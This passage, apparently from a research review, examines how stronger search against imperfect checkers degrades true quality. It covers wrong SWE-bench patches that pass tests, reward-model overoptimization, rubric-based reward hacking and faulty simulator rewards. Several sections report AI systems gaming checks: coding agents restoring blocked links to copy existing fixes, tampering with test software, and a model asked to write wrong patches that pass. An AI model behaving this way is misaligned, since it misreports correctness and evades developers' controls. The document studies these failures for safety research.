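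This supports the strongest form of the claim, in which the true value of the result falls, as in the earlier example of a rare flaw. But it fell only after searching harder had helped for a long stretch. Choosing among 100 solutions gave most of the gain, and using a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

The verifier may also have been fairly crude. A large solution-writer with a small verifier did much better than a small solution-writer with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb.

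The experiment would be hard to repeat on the same problems with current models. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that three large open models reach 96.9% accuracy on this benchmark when the most common of four answers is used. At least one of the four is right 99.0% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would add only 2.1 percentage points.

### Basic tests and extended tests

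Stroebl and colleagues measured the gap with two sets of tests for the same short programming problems. The original benchmarks' basic tests served as the checker, and much more extensive tests that other researchers added later served as the standard for correctness. On one of the two benchmarks, most models wrote at least 200 programs per problem.

Many of the programs that passed only the basic tests contained ordinary mistakes. One problem was to sort number words such as "three" and "one". A program by Code Llama 7B put them in the right order but dropped repeats, much like the faulty sorters that Solar-Lezama describes. Another program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It still passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

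Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts per problem would be best if wrong programs did harm. Each search stopped at the first program that passed the basic tests. A correct program counted as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of a chosen size, and attempts carried no penalty. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With a large enough loss, it was better not to use the model at all.

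The limit is low because the later passes come mostly from hard problems, as in the earlier task-mix calculation. The gap share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear explanation for the difference.

### Better models, smaller gap shares

The same experiment also compared models of different ability, and the gap share showed the opposite trend. The more often a model's first attempt was correct, the smaller the proportion of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. This held across several model families.

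If "stronger search" means a more able searcher, this result is the opposite of what the claim implies. The formula b / (a + b) helps explain it, because a better model writes more correct programs and makes fewer mistakes for the tests to miss. Suppose the basic tests let through one wrong program in ten. A weak model that writes a correct program 30% of the time will write a wrong one that passes 7% of the time, so its gap share is 19%. A strong model that is correct 90% of the time will write a wrong one that passes 1% of the time, so its gap share is about 1%.

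A stronger model's mistakes might also be harder to catch. But even if the tests caught none of them, the gap share in this example would be only 10%, because the model makes mistakes 10% of the time.

Ability and the number of attempts therefore had opposite effects in the same experiment. Many attempts by a cheap model cannot always replace an expensive one. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing programs were wrong more often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

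The result is limited evidence about newer systems, because all the models are old and wrote short programs without any training against these tests. Their false accepts look like unintentional mistakes, which become rarer as a model improves, while deliberate exploitation of a test may not become rarer.

### Wrong patches on SWE-bench

More recent counts come mostly from SWE-bench, a benchmark that again involves repairing real software. Each task gives an AI agent a bug report or feature request from a Python project, and the agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes tests from the project. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks that human developers screened.

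*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 patches by an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 passing patches from three later agents in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

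They also had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix behaved differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong, the figure would be around 30%.

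One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. A mathematics library was rejecting valid points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The bug appeared only in a mode that postpones calculations, and the agent's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The library then accepted the valid points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

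The largest count is in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model wrote new tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also wrote incorrect patches that passed, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

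Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were faulty because they required details specific to the human fix, and they corrected these tests by hand. Leaving those tasks out of the strengthened set lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%.

The number of wrong patches a study finds depends heavily on how thorough its tests are. An earlier set of additional tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. A newer and more thorough set might reject more than 20%.

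Even so, these shares are far below GenProg's 95%. The benchmarks differ, but both use tests from ordinary software projects, and wrong patches that pass are still easy to find. Of the 500 tasks, 251 had at least one accepted patch that failed the new tests, among the patches Yu and colleagues examined. The main difference is probably the search, since a language model is far more likely than a series of random edits to produce a correct patch.

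### Ability on longer tasks

Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models with the same simple agent software, which allows a rough comparison by ability. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Patches that passed the original tests | Of these, rejected by the new tests | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 372 | 82 | 22% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 324 | 95 | 29% |
| GPT-5 nano | 174 | 60 | 34% |
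| gpt-oss-120b | 130 | 29 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The share rejected was between 21% and 23% for the four models with the highest original scores, and between 27% and 30% for the four with the lowest. This trend is in the same direction as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment but much weaker, and the models in between don't follow it closely. The comparison is also imperfect because each model passes a different set of tasks.

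The totals may matter more to someone who uses every patch that passes. Claude 4.5 Opus, the stronger model, produced 82 wrong patches that passed, compared with 12 from Llama 4 Scout, even though its gap share was lower. It also produced 290 patches that passed the new tests too, compared with 28.

Agent software can matter as much as the model. With the simple agent software, 23% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passing patches failed the new tests. With an agent built by the company Sonar, the same model passed slightly more tasks, and only 14% of its passing patches failed the new tests.

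### Searching for the gap on purpose

These agents were trying to solve the tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that were wrong but would pass. It succeeded on nine of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the first round, and on a total of 14 after two more rounds in which it could learn from its failures.

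A longer search found gaps in more tasks, as expected, since it was looking for them. For the other 35 tasks, the audit shows only that this model didn't find a wrong patch in three rounds.

Rajan then looked at 134 earlier submissions to the benchmark. After adjusting for how difficult human developers had rated each task, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with known gaps than on the other 35. This is consistent with agents passing these tasks by landing in the gaps, but the 14 tasks came from just two projects and may have been easier in ways the ratings missed. The reported margin of error, about 2.3 points either way, is too small because it was calculated as if the submissions were independent evidence, though all 134 faced the same 49 tasks.

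Rajan repeated the audit on R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training models. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote incorrect patches that passed the tests on four of the 16 tasks where the audit worked. A model in training would receive full reward for these patches.

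## Experiments with learned reward models

Researchers can check a weak set of program tests by comparing it with a stronger one. A learned reward model is harder to check because it predicts what people prefer, and measuring those preferences at every stage of a search would take a very large number of ratings. In the best-known experiment, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by using a second, larger reward model in place of people.

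This gold model had 6 billion parameters. The team used it to score pairs of answers that a language model had written to ordinary instructions, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons. They then searched against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In most experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

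At first the gold score rose with the proxy score. As the search continued, the proxy score kept rising but the gold score fell.

### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

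The gold score is zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the search method. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β)

and the gold score there is α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

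d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is β × d.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score in a best-of-n search peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 candidates and returns to zero with about 24 million. Whatever the values of α and β, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

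The peak for reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and did not derive them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very short training runs. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is better, because they settled on it using searches of up to 1,000 candidates before running one with up to 60,000, and the new results matched the prediction well.

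Both formulas describe averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher again.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain the fall in the average gold score, as the proofs about tails showed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the search moves towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

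### Larger reward models and more data

As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, which suggests that a larger proxy helps mainly by staying more reliable late in the search.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

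Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to training did not measurably change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that starting point, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which made the proxy more misleading. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

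Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them, although the checker is then no longer fixed. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. By the formula for reinforcement learning, this adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. In the example with β = 0.5, the gold score at the peak is 1.36, and splitting the same distance into four rounds would add about 1.9. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing this to future work.

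### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a fixed set of comparisons as the checker. For each pair of answers, it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and a setting controls how close the policy stays to a reference model.

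In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven different limits on KL divergence. Their gold standard was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

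For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose limits on KL divergence, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, so the decline began before they had seen any comparison twice. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, like their formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the rise and fall in win rates but doesn't show which formula describes it better.

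Rafailov and colleagues explain that a method with no reward model can still overoptimize because the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the data contain only two answers, and each was preferred to the other once. DPO then requires only that the policy favour neither. A policy that gives each answer half the time meets this condition, and so does one that nearly always gives a third answer that nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of their probability to sequences not in the data.

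### How much search the data can support

If a reward model makes errors where it has little data, the safe amount of search should depend on how much data it has. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. Someone compares M pairs of answers, and the policy may then move up to K nats from its starting point. However it uses the comparisons, its average gain in true value obeys

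gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

K sets a limit because a policy can shift an average only so far within its KL budget. Picking the best of 1,000 answers uses 5.9 nats, which limits the shift to 3.4 standard deviations. Picking with a perfect scorer would shift the average by 3.2 standard deviations, so the limit is fairly tight.

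The limit set by M follows from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

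Suppose 1% of answers suit any given prompt. With 600 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 2.3 standard deviations, and moving more than 2.6 nats doesn't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and the useful budget is 8.7 nats. Each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to the useful budget, roughly what best-of-n uses when the number of candidates doubles. So twice as much data supports a search through about twice as many candidates, but the gain in true value grows very slowly.

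In this model, the limit levels off when search goes beyond the useful budget, but the true value doesn't fall. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true value, given the comparisons. Answers that no comparison covers get an average score, so a longer search is no more likely to choose them. A real reward model may give some of those answers very high scores, and further search can then lower the true value instead of merely wasting computing power. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, weak Goodhart then becomes strong Goodhart.

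To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched through up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The fit stayed close when about a third of the labels were wrong, and when an idealized form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. But log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula.

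The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. The fits describe how the height of the peak changes as the data grow, but not how quickly the gold score falls beyond the peak.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Many developers now score open-ended answers with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one question, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", and a language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong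 one. A panel of three more advanced models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics and served as the gold standard.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started marking as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. It is a kind of gap share that covers only newly passed criteria.

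| Training run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Science, weak verifier | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, strong verifier | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

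Longer training raised the gap share with the weak verifier, as the claim predicts, but not with the strong one. Some of the strong verifier's new passes were still wrong.

Training also increased the difference between the verifiers. Before training, the weak verifier wrongly accepted about two to four times as many criteria as the strong one. Over the training runs, it wrongly accepted about seven times as many new ones. But the kinds of mistake hardly changed during training, and they were similar for both verifiers. About a third of the wrong passes, for instance, were for criteria with two requirements, of which the answer met only one. The models apparently found more and more gaps of the same kinds.

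HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same contrast. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong one, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The drop under the weak verifier was about a fifth of the earlier gain, so the model still ended well above its starting point. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its own scores give 19%.)

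Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell roughly when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak verifier's score was still rising near the end of training.

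Even with the strong verifier, the rubrics still had gaps. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. In the medical run with the strong verifier, a panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and more complete, but they were less accurate, and their average rating for conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8 out of 7.

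This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes that the proxy omits. Even a verifier that applied every criterion perfectly would reward a model for adding material if the rubric hardly penalized padding. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for this explanation, and they did not try adding more penalties to the rubrics.

A more accurate judge is not always better to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached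 the higher peak gold rating.

In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These are Elo ratings, calculated from pairwise contests, and the two scales are separate.) The judge's accuracy on human-written stories was evidently a poor predictor of how well it would rate the policy's later writing. The experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge also had different training.

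More search didn't always hurt. With a judge that answered immediately, Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point. The peak gold rating rose from 357 under the tightest limit to 1,122 under the loosest.

### Larger policies

In the experiments described above, the search grew stronger through more selection or longer training. Gao and colleagues also tested a more capable searcher, comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. One might expect the larger policy to find the reward model's errors sooner and exploit them more.

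The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from the search, but both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The difference between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. These results held for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the team saw similar ones with a much larger reward model. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one.

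A policy with five times as many parameters did not overoptimize more, and its answers were better overall. This result goes against the claim for one kind of search strength, the size of the policy.

Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Training with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian updating, with the original policy as the prior and the reward model as the evidence. On this view, the search makes high-scoring answers more common among those the policy already gives. A larger policy starts out imitating human answers better, but the reward model reweights its answers in the same way, so its extra ability is not used to find errors in the reward model.

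They tested only two sizes, and later experiments gave more mixed results. In the closest match, the rubric study, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with the weak verifier, using policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, including the original, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel also gave the larger policies higher scores.

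In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized the most, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. But in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy improves both the checker and the searcher. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of a better searcher.

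Raychev and colleagues kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the policy from 0.6 billion to 8 billion. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies got higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, gold ratings for the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while those for the 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and those for the 8-billion policy at about step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak, but training every size for the same number of steps would have taken it furthest past its peak. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the exact steps may not mean much.

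These experiments suggest that a training length safe for a small policy may be too long for a larger one, but they don't show that larger policies generally exploit a fixed learned checker more.

Gao and colleagues warn against extending their result to much more capable systems. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They considered it plausible that later systems could do so, and that the formulas might then no longer hold. A policy that can figure out how its checker works could look for answers that fool it, rather than just reweighting the answers it would have given anyway.

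### The gold standard is also a proxy

All of these experiments are limited because the gold standard is itself a model. Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy differed from the gold model, but not how far the gold model differed from what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A gold model trained on such feedback would score the trick as a success.

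The riddle is a small example of the problem. The gold model gave the pothole answer, picked from 30,000 candidates, a score of 0.55, and gave "A sponge", picked from ten, only 0.48. Most people would say "A sponge" is the better answer.

The error can make overoptimization look smaller or larger than it is. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the experiment will miss some of it. If the gold model penalizes something that people are happy with, the experiment will show a decline that they wouldn't notice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one from another model family, notes that its gold judge "is not ground truth".

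Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, within the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong verifier scored 80, about the same as the panel members, so the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected a criterion that the strong verifier passed. The weak verifier scored about 75, so its higher exploitation rate is harder to attribute to panel errors. The check also used answers from older models, which had not trained against any of these verifiers.

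The choice of gold standard can reverse the result. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose by almost half, but when the panel models compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they rated the trained model's answers slightly worse overall than the original model's. HealthBench also uses rubrics, though physicians wrote them, and about three quarters of the rubrics' weight is on things an answer should contain.

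In the story-writing experiment, the gold model answered immediately and came from the same model family as the judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from two of the matched pairs of runs, it chose those from the immediate-answer runs in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one of these runs, 94% of the stories with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

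## Training runs against a fixed programmed reward

When the reward is a formula or a set of tests, researchers can often write a second program that measures what they wanted, keep it out of training, and compare its results with the reward. This program can serve as the gold standard in place of another model's scores.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for tasks in four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they kept the reward and the simulator fixed and trained neural networks of different sizes. Within a task, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

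Laidlaw and colleagues later used a version of one of the traffic tasks, in which the reward is average speed but the designer wants short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

To see why stopping raises the reward, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30, and the overall average rises to 28.6. Over 2.7 kilometres, every trip takes 100 seconds if the car merges. If it waits ten minutes instead, the other drivers each save ten seconds, but the average trip takes at least 114. A longer wait adds to the average commute but can't lower the stopped car's speed, which is already zero.

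The table shows all nine rewards.

| Task | What the designer wanted | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes and gentle driving | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
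| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Same | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Reward for surviving without shooting | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

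The true reward fell in five of nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain network size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

### What separates the two groups

Whether the true reward fell seems to depend on the kind of fault in the programmed reward. Four of the rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell in only one of these cases. The other five replaced a measurement, left one out or took it in only one place, and the true reward fell in four of them. These nine cases were hand-picked, so they are only weak evidence of a pattern.

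Pan and colleagues looked at the correlation between the faulty reward and the true one. The true reward didn't fall where the correlation was very high, and it fell most where the correlation was negative. But in several cases it fell even though the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was also lower for fully trained networks than for networks early in training, so an early measurement can overstate how closely the two rewards agree.

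A badly wrong reward formula can still be harmless, as with the Riverraid reward for surviving without shooting. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised their real score because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. However, some networks found a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of the level, which let it survive without playing.

A doctor might consider the insulin result a success, though a patient who has to pay for the insulin might consider it a failure. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. At the study's prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units.

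Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each on a single task. Longer training on the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same faulty reward. A reward that is safe against one kind of stronger search may therefore fail against another. Finer control of the cars and better data on infections also lowered the true reward, but these two results support the claim less clearly because the faulty reward stayed about the same.

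### Coding agents that look up the fix

Language models that train on real software bugs have a loophole that the simulators lacked. Someone has already fixed each bug, and an agent may be able to find the fix online or in the project's stored history and copy it. The copied patch usually works, so it would satisfy a user who only wanted that bug fixed. But the developer wants a model that can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, so the copied patch falls in the gap between what the checker rewards and what the developer wants.

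*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a coding agent on such tasks. The team had already removed later versions of the code and the links to each project's online copy. Late in training, the agent began to restore those links or download the history by other means. The agent needed network access to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut off access entirely. It blocked any command that combined the project's web address with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

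The report plots the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified over training, with and without this block. The unblocked score counts copied fixes as successes, so a rise doesn't show how much the agent really improved. With the block, the agent kept learning, and its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The team inspected attempts by hand and found that the block had effectively eliminated the exploits.

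Other developers have met the same problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) counted commands that suggest Qwen3-32B was looking up the fixes while it trained in environments that still contained them. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also copied working code from leftover builds and duplicate folders. Both reports confirm that models find these shortcuts during training, but neither gives what share of solutions exploited a gap.

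*The Verification Horizon* (2026), also by the Qwen Team, does include enough numbers to calculate one. The team trained Qwen-Turbo with tests alone, and again with tests plus a monitor that penalized suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix. It then used the monitor to classify the results on three versions of SWE-bench. The table shows the averages, and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

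| | Trained on tests alone | Trained with tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Flagged share of passes | 42% | 1% |

The model trained on tests alone passed more tasks, but far fewer without a shortcut. During its training, the overall pass rate could rise while the rate of passes not flagged for a shortcut dropped sharply near the end. If a flagged pass is worth nothing, this supports the strongest form of the claim, that more search makes the result worse.

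The comparison is less clean because the same monitor was used to train one model and to grade both. A model that learns to avoid the flagged patterns may still use others. The team kept adding new patterns during training, which reduces this risk but means the monitored model did not face a fixed checker. The grading also counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Many of those tasks could probably have been solved honestly, since the monitored model's total pass rate was only about eight points lower.

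In a separate count of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on training tasks, 60% passed overall. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, and those that tampered with the testing software passed 41% of the time. By the earlier log-odds calculation, training should make retrieval more common and tampering rarer. But the pass rates may be misleading, because an agent might tamper mostly on tasks it can't solve anyway.

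### When a higher pass rate means fewer correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the exact condition for such a decline when the checker accepts every correct answer. Let p be the pass rate and q the gap share. The rate of correct answers is then p × (1 − q), and it falls whenever

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

for a small step of training. At a pass rate of 60% and a gap share of 20%, the model answers 48% of tasks correctly. Raising the pass rate by one point adds 0.8 points of correct answers, and raising the gap share by one point removes 0.6. Correctness therefore falls once the gap share rises more than 1.33 times as fast as the pass rate.

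They also prove that no monitor can detect the decline from the training record alone, even if that record includes every answer, verdict and update. The checker gives the same verdicts whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the record would look the same in both cases. A developer needs another source of information about correctness, such as a second checker or a person who audits a sample.

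### Passing without finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) had a second checker that they could compute exactly. Their puzzles describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels, so a model can pass by listing the names of the eastbound trains.

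The stricter checker first renames all the trains and cars, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails.

The team trained two copies of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each, using the same puzzles and training method but different checkers. With the ordinary checker, the ordinary and strict scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stricter checker, the two scores stayed together throughout.

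Longer training thus raised the gap share, while the ability to find real rules stopped improving but did not get worse. The experiment isolates the checker's effect well, but it uses only one run per checker and one kind of puzzle.

Another comparison by Helff and colleagues is harder to interpret. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters used no shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. But the newer model also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles, 81% against 99%, so other differences between the models may have affected the number of shortcuts.

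### Training that left the gap share unchanged

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". But some weak checkers do no measurable harm, at least over an ordinary training run.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared weak and strong tests as the training reward, with the design and the main criteria fixed in advance. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on 250 short tasks for 400 steps. In five runs the reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and in another five it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation.

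Of the programs rewarded under the weak tests, 14.5% failed the larger set of tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An audit found that only about half of the failing programs were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, disputed conventions or time limits.

Training with the stronger tests also made little difference to the model's later performance on new tasks. The advantage was 0.2 percentage points, and the data make an advantage above 0.75 points unlikely. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Neither showed growth in the gap share in new runs of 800 steps, although for one a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected.

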